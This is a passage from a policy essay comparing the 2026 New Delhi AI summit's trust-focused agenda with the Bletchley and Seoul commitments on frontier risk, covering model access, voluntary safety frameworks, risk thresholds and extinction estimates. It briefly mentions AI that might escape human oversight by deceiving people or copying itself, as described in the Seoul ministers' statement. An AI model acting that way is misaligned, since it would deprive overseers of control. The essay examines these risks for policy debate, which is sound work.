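The choice of projects is good, particularly the guidance for buyers, which could help them use test results in their decisions. By the end of May the network had called for "independent evaluation capacity, not just industry self-reporting" in a submission to the UN and had announced a sixth project, a Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) names Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate as co-chairs and says the first edition is due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. The idea resembles a proposal in Oxford Martin AI Governance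 Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) for the New Delhi summit to commission a review, led by developing countries, of how AI helps and harms people once it is in use.

A report can show donors what is missing, but it would be a pity if writing it took researchers away from the benchmarks. Ravindran raised a related worry at the launch, noting that other safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. The same few specialists could end up attending all their meetings. The network also has no state behind it, so it can't compel a company to open a model or a ministry to stop using one.

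### Skilled testers with nothing to test

Some of the most capable models of 2026 are closed to nearly all outside testers, even skilled ones. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. A few unnamed Indian organisations had joined by June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

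Such access also proved fragile that month. A US export-control directive forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from another new model, Fable 5 (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). India asked Washington for protection against abrupt cutoffs (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). Two days later, the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, but only for "certain trusted partners" (IANS, *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

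India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, eventually got access to Mythos. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes controlled tests on limited data in an isolated environment. The agency is using Mythos to look for security flaws in software. To evaluate Mythos itself, CERT-In would have to try to make the model misbehave, and it would need different permissions to do that.

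| Kind of access | What a tester can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Ask questions and record the answers | The company can change the model or close the account |
| Downloaded model | Repeat tests, retrain it and remove its safeguards | The strongest models are rarely available |
| Restricted use, as in Glasswing | Use the model for an agreed purpose | Testing the model may be outside that purpose |
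| Evaluation agreement | Look for dangers, sometimes before release | The developer or its government decides who gets one |

For many everyday risks, the first two rows are enough. A clinic in Malawi is far more likely to use an ordinary commercial or downloadable model than Mythos. The ministry can also test the finished chatbot, including its instructions, filters and translation software, without seeing inside the model. Such tests can catch faults that a test of the model alone would miss. Dias considers them essential in developing countries, where companies often build on models from abroad.

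The situation is much worse when the danger comes from other people's use of a model. An attacker can target an Indian power company with a model that no Indian has tested, and the company can't protect itself by refusing to buy that model. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported IT secretary S. Krishnan as saying in early July that India could do 60 to 70 per cent of its security testing with models it already had. Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that substitutes offer 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. These are different claims, and neither is very reassuring, because the remaining 30 to 40 per cent could include the attacks that matter most.

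In the Singh and Ravindran interview, Nidhi Singh said that a small number of countries controlled the strongest models. Ravindran corrected her, saying "Two countries," and said he had no good answer.

### A shared institution, public purchasing and diplomacy

One proposal is for countries to pool resources. Dias wants a global assurance network that includes developers as well as governments and testers, and the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for a publicly funded "CERN for AI", a set of research centres in different countries with a central hub. The forum's plan covers building AI as well as governing it, but a shared audit institution could be organised the same way. Ten countries, for example, could share one red team and one set of chips, and each would need only its own language experts.

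CERN, the European physics laboratory, owns the accelerator its scientists use, but an audit institution wouldn't own the models it tests. It would need developers' consent or a law compelling them to give access, and the countries most likely to join have no jurisdiction over the main developers. Members would also have to agree on who pays, who hosts the institution and what happens when a member's product fails its tests. The institution would still be useful for testing commercial and downloadable models, where permission is less of a problem, and it could start with those.

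Public purchasing needs no new institution, and Aneja thinks it can help developing countries shape the market. A health ministry could buy a chatbot only if the supplier lets independent testers try it in local languages, publishes the results, allows a new test after every major update, and lets the ministry cancel the contract if the chatbot fails. These terms would give officials contractual authority even where no AI law exists.

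Making access for testing a condition of purchase works best for large buyers. Ravindran suggests that India use access to its market as leverage, and Dias cites an estimate that India accounts for 16 per cent of visitors to ChatGPT, second only to the United States. Many of those visitors pay nothing, so the figure overstates India's commercial weight, but few companies would want to lose the country. Losing Malawi would matter little to them. Small countries could buy jointly, as governments in the Americas have long done with vaccines. But a contract covers only what governments buy, and many patients will use a free chatbot on their own phones. A ministry may also be dealing with a local reseller who has no power to give it access to the underlying model.

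Ravindran thinks access to restricted models has become a matter between states, since governments are likely to decide what companies may share. In June, the United States and India were discussing a predictable framework for sharing frontier AI, according to Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026). Most developing countries have much less to offer in such talks than India does, and a series of private deals could leave them further behind. A new government can also withdraw access that its predecessor granted, and a country that depends on Washington's goodwill may hesitate to publish embarrassing test results for an American model.

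Ravindran would prefer India to join the two leading countries by building its own frontier models. That would take years and enormous sums of money, and it would not help Kenya. In the meantime, India could ask for evaluation rights in its talks with the United States, including permission to test safeguards in Indian languages and share the findings with other developing countries. American developers would also benefit, because they have few people who can check whether a model refuses to help with fraud when asked in Santali.

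## How the New Delhi agenda compares with Bletchley and Seoul

These summits had dealt with access to the strongest models from the start, and India was still negotiating for that access in 2026. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, a small group of governments and AI companies agreed that states should help test new models before release. In Seoul six months later, companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. The New Delhi working group was also interested in testing, but it focused on the systems that governments buy and use.

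### Bletchley: risks at the frontier

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the summit's declaration, published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause harm through deliberate misuse or by acting against human intentions in ways that nobody could control. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". India, Brazil and Japan, which later chaired the working group, took part.

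The signatories also said they singled out these models because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their dangers hard to predict. If that is right, a developer has to test a model to find out whether it is safe, and can't show this just by checking its design, as an engineer might with a bridge. The signatories gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for this testing. They themselves planned shared research on the risks, national policies based on risk, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside governments.

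The agreement on testing came on the second day, at a smaller meeting. Governments and developers accepted that both had a role in testing models before and after release, for threats to national security as well as harm to society. Only ten countries and the EU joined the companies in the agreement, without India, Brazil or China, and Britain recorded it in a non-binding chair's statement. It gave governments no power to delay a release, even if they found a serious danger. Tejas Bharadwaj, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, makes the deal sound broader and firmer than it was by writing that countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before deployment.

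Some of this testing happened in late 2024, when the British and American institutes examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. Both companies had agreed to the testing, which no law required.

Britain also commissioned a scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to summarise the evidence on the risks of advanced AI without recommending policies. Participating governments nominated an advisory panel, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran. He therefore knew the research on frontier risk well when he chaired the New Delhi group, which concentrated on other subjects.

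### Seoul: thresholds and a promise to stop

In Seoul in May 2024, leaders, ministers and companies adopted separate texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU attached a statement of intent on the science of AI safety to their declaration. They wanted a network of safety institutes whose members would share information about models, monitor incidents and create evaluations together. According to the text from the Australian government, they also considered "the establishment of shared technical resources" for this science. That phrase, from 21 months before the New Delhi summit, comes close to describing the Trusted AI Commons, though India was not a signatory.

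India did sign the ministers' statement the next day, on AI that might help with chemical or biological weapons or escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe if nobody reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. That somewhat overstated the agreement, because the ministers had written only of an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration".

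Sixteen companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' copy of the text, the companies promised to continue with a model only if the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could achieve that.

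Suppose a company fears that its new model will help amateurs break into hospital networks. It recruits 120 people with no hacking experience, splits them into three equal groups, and asks them to attack a copy of one. Before the trial, it has declared that an increase of more than 10 percentage points in the success rate would be intolerable.

| Group | Successful attacks | Increase over no AI |
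|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 of 40 (5%) | – |
| Model without safeguards | 14 of 40 (35%) | 30 points |
| Model with safeguards | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2.5 points |

Without safeguards, the model is far above the threshold, but the safeguards bring the increase down to 2.5 points, so the company may release it. If the safeguards had failed and the company had found no better ones, it would have had to withhold the model. A thief who stole the model's weights, the numerical settings that make it work, could remove the safeguards. The commitments therefore also require companies to protect the weights of unreleased models.

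The figure of 10 is the weak point because the company chose it. A rival that chose 40 could release the same model with no safeguards. The commitments only partly address this by asking companies to explain how they set their thresholds and to give examples of intolerable situations. The trial is also small. With 40 people in a group, the true success rate with safeguards could plausibly be as high as 20 per cent, which might put the increase above the threshold. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on how certain they must be that it hasn't.

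Developers have since also used the word "threshold" in a weaker sense. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats a threshold as a sign that a model needs closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. In the hospital example, a 10-point increase would be a reason to run a bigger trial. Such warnings are useful, but a company that sets only thresholds of this kind has not kept its Seoul promise, which was also to say when it would stop.

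Companies were to set their thresholds for unacceptable risk with advice from trusted outsiders, including their "home governments" where appropriate. The commitments define a home government by the location of a company's headquarters. Nine of the 16 companies had their headquarters in the United States, and the rest were in Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Britain did not qualify, although it had organised the process and Google DeepMind is in London. India, Brazil and Japan, which chaired the New Delhi group, had no company on the list and so had no stated role in setting the thresholds.

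### Paris changes the subject

The agenda changed direction at the Paris summit in February 2025, a year before New Delhi. France called it the AI Action Summit and, with India as co-chair, gave much more time to jobs, energy use and access to AI. In the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, signatories noted the companies' commitments but adopted no thresholds. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the reliability of public information), but made no such promise about weapons or loss of control. Their next milestones included a summit in Kigali, an ethics forum in Thailand and the UN's AI for Good summit, but no meeting devoted to frontier risk.

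India, Brazil and Japan signed the common text, but Britain and the United States, two of the governments that had done most to promote frontier testing, refused. The signatories had already agreed to a broader agenda by the time India began planning its own summit, and India broadened it further.

### The same five questions

The New Delhi group's work is most comparable to what governments and companies wrote at Bletchley and Seoul about the risks they meant to reduce. For New Delhi, the table covers only the Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note.

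| Question | Bletchley and Seoul | The working group in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms? | Mainly severe ones, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Mainly everyday ones, such as bias, misinformation and errors |
| Which systems? | Frontier models | Any AI system that a country uses or regulates |
| Who must act? | Developers above all, then their governments and the safety institutes | Governments that choose to, with volunteers who contribute tools |
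| What counts as evidence? | Tests of dangerous abilities, including before release, and an international scientific report | Benchmarks, audits and red-teaming that each country adapts |
| What happens if nothing is done? | Possible catastrophe; a company without adequate safeguards has promised to stop | Principles stay on paper; nobody has promised to stop anything |

The two agendas overlap most on harms, though they give them different weight. The Bletchley signatories listed fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias among the issues that needed attention, mentioned AI's ability to produce deceptive content, and called all of these "critically important" and urgent. However, their plan for joint work listed only research and policy on frontier risk. The New Delhi agenda included tools to address bias, and the Commons also has a place for red-teaming, which testers can use to look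 for severe dangers as well as unfairness.

The companies at Seoul promised more on deepfakes than the New Delhi group seems to have proposed. They committed to developing ways for users to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated. Deepfakes were therefore already a concern at the summits before New Delhi, alongside catastrophic risks.

The same product can fall under both agendas. If a Kenyan hospital buys a chatbot built on a frontier model, the Seoul commitments cover how the model's developer tests it for severe risks and secures its weights. The hospital could use tools from the Commons to check whether the chatbot gives correct dosages in Swahili. The Seoul thresholds are meant to catch mass harm, so a model well below all of them can still get dosages wrong. Testing the dosages doesn't show whether the model could help someone attack the hospital's network.

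Responsibility moved from AI developers to users. The Seoul commitments cover developers' own decisions, such as whether to release a model. The Commons and the note are mainly for governments, most of which have no frontier developer to supervise. Officials can use a shared benchmark without a developer's permission, which is a practical advantage over the Seoul commitments. But only the developer can properly fix a fault in the underlying model.

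The two agendas also involve different decisions, which require different evidence. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know the worst that a determined person could do with it, so testers try to draw out its full abilities. A ministry choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it fails ordinary patients. Averages over realistic questions help the ministry but are nearly useless to the developer, because a model that refuses 999 dangerous requests and answers one may still give an attacker what he needs.

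Neither agenda penalizes inaction, but they differ in what follows a bad test result. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that can't reduce an intolerable risk must abandon the model or break a public promise. By contrast, a government that uses the Commons and finds that its welfare software discriminates has not promised to do anything about it.

### What carried over and what dropped out

Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought New Delhi's emphasis on cooperation and shared tools almost seemed like a return to the first summit, at Bletchley (Casovan). Most commentators describe the summits as moving steadily away from Bletchley, but her reading fits the work on tools well. The Bletchley signatories wanted safety-testing tools and stronger public-sector expertise, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries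 build capacity. In Seoul, ministers planned to share evaluation datasets and recognised the need for tests that take account of culture and language. The Commons would put these intentions into practice for countries that the institutes' network mostly leaves out.

Shared science carried over less completely from Bletchley and Seoul. Contributors to the Commons would share testing methods, which is useful science, but the scientific report gives governments a common account of which risks are real and how strong the evidence is. Bengio's team published the report's second edition in early February 2026, two weeks before the summit. The leaders' declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs does not mention it, and neither CPPR nor Ravindran describes it as part of the working group's outputs.

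All the agreements were voluntary. The signatories "resolved" at Bletchley and stated "shared intent" in Seoul, while in New Delhi they explicitly used the words "voluntary and non-binding". India's wording was more candid, but the legal effect is the same.

Casovan's comparison doesn't hold for the parts of the earlier agenda that restrained developers. Three things are missing from the accounts that CPPR and Ravindran give of the working group's outputs:

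- **Thresholds.** There is no level of risk at which anyone should stop, or even look more closely.
- **Severe-risk scenarios.** Nothing corresponds to the ministers' account of how a model might help with weapons or escape oversight.
- **Testing before release.** A government can test a system before buying it, but by then the underlying model is usually already on the market.

The organisers never asked the group to set a threshold, and a repository would be an odd place for one. The omission matters because no other part of the New Delhi programme took up the subject. The companies' new pledges, on usage statistics and testing across languages, have no thresholds either. However, the Seoul commitments had no expiry date, so the 2024 promises still applied to companies that signed both.

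### How far the Seoul promises were kept

The Seoul texts are stronger than the New Delhi ones, but by 2026 the results were much more modest than the texts.

| Promise or plan in Seoul | Due | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the scientific report | Before Paris | Done in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026 |
| Link the safety institutes in a network | No date | Launched in November 2024 and later renamed |
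| Publish company safety frameworks | Before Paris | At least 14 of 20 companies by March 2025 |
| Propose shared thresholds for severe risk | Before Paris | Consultation and expert talks, but no agreed thresholds |
| Withhold models whose risks are intolerable | No date | Hard to check, and leading companies have added exceptions |

The count of frameworks comes mostly from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It had already analysed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by March 2025 it had nine more to compare, plus similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The UK and Republic of Korea governments had added companies shortly before the Paris summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had no framework ready at the summit, when they were due.

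This is a fairly good record for a voluntary promise, though the Seoul commitments explain only part of it. The three leading developers had published their first policies before they signed, and the UK government asked for frameworks only from companies that had not already produced one. The commitments probably had more effect on companies such as Naver and G42, which had less reason to write a policy on their own.

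On paper, many of the frameworks contain what Seoul required. METR looked for common elements that included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, safeguards on use, and conditions for halting a release. Companies' practice is less consistent. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, concludes that reporting standards vary between companies, that outside scrutiny differs a lot, and that companies more often than not put speed before safety. This judgement is about the industry in general, but it fits the weakest clause of the Seoul text, in which companies agree to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company can comply by stating that nobody outside checks its work.

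The Seoul commitments are worded loosely enough that people can disagree about whether a company has kept them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The parliamentarians had a reasonable complaint, because information about risks is most useful before people start using a model. But Google could plausibly claim to have complied, because the companies had promised "public transparency" without saying when they would provide it.

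The promise to withhold a dangerous model has weakened the most. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the decision publicly. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that nobody would benefit if it paused while less careful developers continued.

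The argument is serious because if four companies are close to building the same dangerous model and one stops, the world may get the model a few weeks later from a less careful developer. But the Seoul promise was supposed to deal with this problem by having the main competitors promise the same thing at the same time. If each company can make an exception when another goes ahead, one company breaking the promise frees all the others from it. The text is unclear about whether such exceptions are allowed. Companies may change their approaches if they publish their reasons, as both did, but the sentence about not developing or deploying a model makes no exception for what competitors do.

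Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company has kept this promise. A company may abandon a dangerous model during development and never mention it, and if it releases a model rated just below the threshold, it may have judged the risk correctly or may have wanted to meet a launch date. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations shows that a developer will sometimes give up sales for security. Because this was still a deployment, though a limited one, it falls short of the extreme case the companies described in Seoul.

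Governments did less well than companies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the OECD ran an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds, and that at the Paris summit it joined the UK's AI Security Institute in convening specialists from AI companies, civil society, and the nuclear and aviation industries. The choice of industries was sensible, but the comparison with aviation also shows why the work is slow. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate from the reliability of each part and from decades of flights. Nobody has a comparable record for a newly released AI model, which may also face attackers searching for a request that makes it fail.

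Governments could have agreed on something cruder, such as a list of abilities that would require outside testing before release. The 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul had nine months before Paris to propose one, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration includes such a list. Companies therefore still decide for themselves which risks are intolerable, except where national or European law requires otherwise.

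## Was it right to put trust before frontier risk?

The leaders who met in New Delhi could have taken up the unfinished work on risk thresholds. Instead, they left frontier risk, meaning severe danger from the most capable models, out of their declaration. The organisers never published a full defence of this choice, but most of one can be found in Singh and Ravindran. It rests on four claims:

- Countries that need AI for basic services lose more from slow adoption than from a remote chance of catastrophe.
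- People will adopt AI only if they trust it.
- Trust includes safety, so work on trust covers safety too.
- Voluntary texts bring in more states than binding ones.

This is a fairly good defence of the working group, which had a few months and very little money and chose a job few others were doing. It is a much weaker defence of the leaders, who could have added a paragraph on frontier risk without taking anything away from the Trusted AI Commons.

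### One in a million

Ravindran said it would be wrong to open a conversation in developing countries with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI", or one chance in a million. He probably picked the number for effect, but it matters to his argument because a risk that small would be easy to leave until last.

Published estimates are far higher. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the median answer in 2023 was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similar, which is 50,000 times Ravindran's figure. The survey is weak evidence of the true risk, because AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, most of those invited didn't reply, and one version of the question produced a median of 10 per cent instead. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that such speculation distracts society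 from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. But people with a good forecasting record also gave much higher figures than Ravindran's. In a 2022 tournament, these "superforecasters" put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent.

The public argument has since become more heated. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The New Indian Express (*UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, according to Chen in China's Global Times (*AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, 2026).

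The number's importance depends on what safety work can achieve. The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and that better safety work would cut the risk by one part in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (Ravindran's remark) | 8,000 | 8 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 30 million | 30,000 |
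| 5% (surveyed researchers) | 400 million | 400,000 |

If the safety work delayed good health chatbots by a year, and the delay led to 1,000 deaths in each of 50 countries, the total would be 50,000. Ravindran's conclusion would then follow from his own figure and even from the superforecasters' figure, but not from the researchers'. His argument therefore holds without the one-in-a-million figure, but only if the safety work causes the delay.

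Work on frontier risk usually wouldn't delay the use of AI in developing countries. When a laboratory in London tests whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen, a clinic in Malawi can go on using the chatbot it already has. The work would cause a delay if a developer withheld a model that the clinic wanted, or if talk of extinction frightened officials away from useful tools. Ravindran seems to have had the second problem in mind. It is a good reason not to open a summit in a developing country with extinction, but not a good one for leaving frontier risk out of the final text.

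The benefits of adoption are uncertain too. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute criticised an "almost utopian belief" that AI can solve decades-old problems such as poverty. A chatbot that gives good pregnancy advice saves few lives if the nearest clinic has no midwife.

### What models could do by April

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wants people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only reasonably infer, according to Chen. Any estimate of the probability of extinction is an inference, but by April 2026 the danger from AI hacking was much closer to being known.

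On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Chaudhuri 2026, *Securing Access to Frontier AI*). According to Kapoor and Zutshi, India's cybersecurity agency warned that frontier models could support multi-stage attacks.

This reverses part of Ravindran's reasoning. He said existential risk was a fine topic for countries that don't rely on AI for their most basic services. But a country that relies on software for basic services has more to lose from cyberattacks. Most Indians have a digital identity, and payments by phone are nearly universal. The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026) reported fears that this successful adoption makes India more vulnerable to models like Mythos. If an attack stops digital payments for a week, a pensioner whose pension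 arrives by phone can't buy food, while one who collects cash at the post office may hardly notice.

By June, Ravindran took these capabilities seriously. He compared them to "black swan events" that nobody had really expected, and he found it even more worrying that models anyone can download were becoming powerful too. But he thought the situation was less catastrophic than people could make it sound. Defenders who move quickly can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and he expects such checks will soon be routine in testing all software.

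He may well be right about new software from companies with many engineers, but old systems are harder to fix. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes that India must update or replace the legacy systems in its critical infrastructure. A hospital may depend on a program whose supplier closed ten years ago, and finding a flaw in it is little help if nobody can write the patch. Experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also expect attackers to gain, predicting that losses from cybercrime by 2031 would be about 52 per cent higher if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly.

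None of this shows that AI will cause extinction, and Ravindran was consistent in fearing hackers while calling "existential risk" an overused term. But someone who says that almost nobody foresaw April's models has little basis for one-in-a-million confidence about later ones. His contrast between better public services and a remote catastrophe also leaves out dangers that are close and severe but survivable. The summit's organisers couldn't have known about Mythos, which came later, but they did know that the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity in 2023.

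### Adoption without trust

The claim that adoption requires trust is true of products that people can refuse. A doctor who distrusts an X-ray tool will leave it switched off. NeGD's *Trust Must Be Designed, Not Assumed* reports that speakers at one summit session argued that trust is "a design choice", which developers must build in from the start through human oversight and risk-based regulation. That advice is sensible for developers of products like the X-ray tool.

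Many people can't refuse the automated systems that make decisions about them. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) recalls the organisation's research on Telangana, where automated welfare decisions exclude thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. The state adopted the software because officials trusted it, regardless of whether the families did. Greater public trust could even have made things worse, because a family that believes the computer is always right is less likely to appeal.

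The survey figures on regular use and willingness to trust suggest that many people who have a choice also use AI without trusting it. Trust is therefore one of several causes of adoption, along with price, convenience and requirements to use AI. A government that mainly wants adoption can get a lot of it without making any system more trustworthy.

### Whether a wider term protects a narrower concern

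Ravindran's defence depends most on the claim that trust covers safety. But even if the definition of trust includes safety, safety can still get no attention.

Ravindran uses "trust and safety" very broadly. He said that for him "the trust and safety conversation includes job displacement", because he doesn't think AI is ready to act independently and sees danger in letting it take over people's roles. That is reasonable, but it also means that a company's statistics on how office workers use chatbots count as a contribution to safety. If the definition is broad enough, a summit can report plenty of safety work without anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities.

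Hospitals have a similar problem with infections. Preventing them is part of patient care, but hospitals still appoint infection-control nurses because everyone on a ward can easily leave a shared concern to somebody else. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* described safety in New Delhi as "now just one among many" topics, and the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group produced nothing on thresholds or severe risks.

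The organisers can reply that the programme included a track on international AI safety coordination, whose closing session brought together ministers and safety specialists, according to Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026). Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, name AI Safety Connect among several meetings held around the summit that have become more formal venues for discussing safety and ethics as the official agenda has moved away from both. The wider term therefore left room to discuss safety, but the declaration didn't reflect that discussion.

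Some dangers got little attention even in discussion. NanoBits' newsletter *IndiaAI Impact Summit* (2026) used AI tools to sort and summarise the livestreamed sessions, and noted that the governance sessions included little about biosecurity, although more than 1,500 AI tools for biological design exist. Child safety got more attention, with thousands of views for one session.

### The 60 per cent

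Ravindran's main evidence that the summit didn't neglect safety is his estimate that more than 60 per cent of events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". In its written summary of the interview, Carnegie India replaced access with trust and wrote that more than 60 per cent of events focused on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", which makes the summit sound much more concerned with safety.

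It isn't clear how many events there were. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) analysed 793 public events, NanoBits found 529 livestreamed sessions, and Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* gives 400 official sessions. Sixty per cent could therefore mean anywhere from 240 to 476 events.

The newsletter's figures allow a rough check. The newsletter sorted the 529 sessions into 14 categories. The three largest were society and social good (124), AI governance and policy (92), and education and skills (57), so no other category had more than 57. Even if every governance session and another whole category of 57 were about safety, the total would be 149, or 28 per cent. Some safety sessions may have been in other categories, and software that sorts videos makes mistakes, but this probably affected too few sessions to close the gap.

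Ravindran's actual claim is more plausible. The three largest categories make up 52 per cent of the sessions, and many of those sessions dealt with access in some sense. Adding a few dozen sessions on international cooperation would bring the total to 60 per cent. But counted that way, the figure mostly measures how much people talked about access, and nobody accuses India of neglecting access.

### What voluntary texts bought

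The organisers' most obvious success was the list of signatories. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) calls it "a great sign" that the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Russia all endorsed the same text, some of them amid wars and other disputes. Brookings notes that all the G7 countries signed too. Few of these governments would have accepted binding rules, and the United States certainly wouldn't have.

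However, the Paris statement was also voluntary, and Britain and the United States still refused to sign it. A text's subject evidently matters as much as whether it is binding. This gives the organisers a possible but doubtful excuse, that a paragraph on frontier risk would have lost them Washington's signature. Kapoor and Zutshi report that the US testing body has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to vet models before release. American officials seem to object much more to other people's rules for frontier models than to testing the models.

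The AI Now Institute objects that voluntary commitments can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. This is partly unfair, since the Seoul commitments got several companies to publish safety frameworks for the first time. But those commitments set a deadline, so anyone could see who was late. The New Delhi declaration has no way to track whether signatories do what they said, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. India could have added a date and a short annual report without making anything binding. *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026), published just after the summit, also recommended a timetable for implementation.

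India also showed it would accept firmer terms in a smaller group. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on supply chains for AI and computer chips, as its twelfth member. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, writes in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that the pact obliges members to align their export and security policies. If he is right, India put wide support ahead of firm commitments for the principles but not for chips.

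### Brazil's objection

Brazil co-chaired the working group but wanted more from the summit than it got. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the meeting that when a few companies control algorithms and digital infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". In *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, the Brazilian journalist Tatiana Dias (2026) writes that he wanted states to negotiate rules together, preferably through the United Nations. In 2025, under Brazil's presidency, the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes India, had called on the UN to take the lead in writing global rules for AI.

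In the New Delhi declaration, the signatories call for "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies and other organisations take part alongside governments. The declaration mentions neither multilateralism nor the UN. Görgen says Lula was reluctant to sign for this reason and agreed only at the last minute, though Görgen doesn't say how he knows.

In a multilateral negotiation, Brazil's vote formally counts as much as that of the United States, and Google has no seat. In a multistakeholder negotiation, those with money and expertise tend to have more influence, and Görgen fears that developing countries would be left as customers and suppliers of data. He cites ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, where he thinks companies gained control and civil society's role was merely decorative.

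His other historical example weakens his argument. He warns that the AI summits could repeat the World Summit on the Information Society, which led to decades of talk and little change, but that was a UN process. Putting the UN in charge gives every state a vote without making the states that own the technology agree to anything.

Ravindran's recollection that the chairs agreed on the substance of their work is consistent with all this. A repository of tests doesn't settle who should write the world's rules, so Brazil could support the Commons and still dislike the declaration. Brazil was also not asking for a return to Bletchley. Lula complained about market power and data, and a treaty that dealt with both might not cover weapons or loss of control. Brazil's own dependence also limits how hard it can push. Lula met Google's chief executive after his speech, and according to a study Dias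 cites, the Brazilian state spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years.

### Rights, liability and who was in the room

Human rights groups criticized the summit from the opposite side to people worried about frontier risk. Amnesty International said leaders praised India's technology while concerns about facial recognition and automated welfare were "papered over". It wants binding rules, including bans on technologies incompatible with human rights. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, complained that human rights went unmentioned and that there was no room to discuss regulation.

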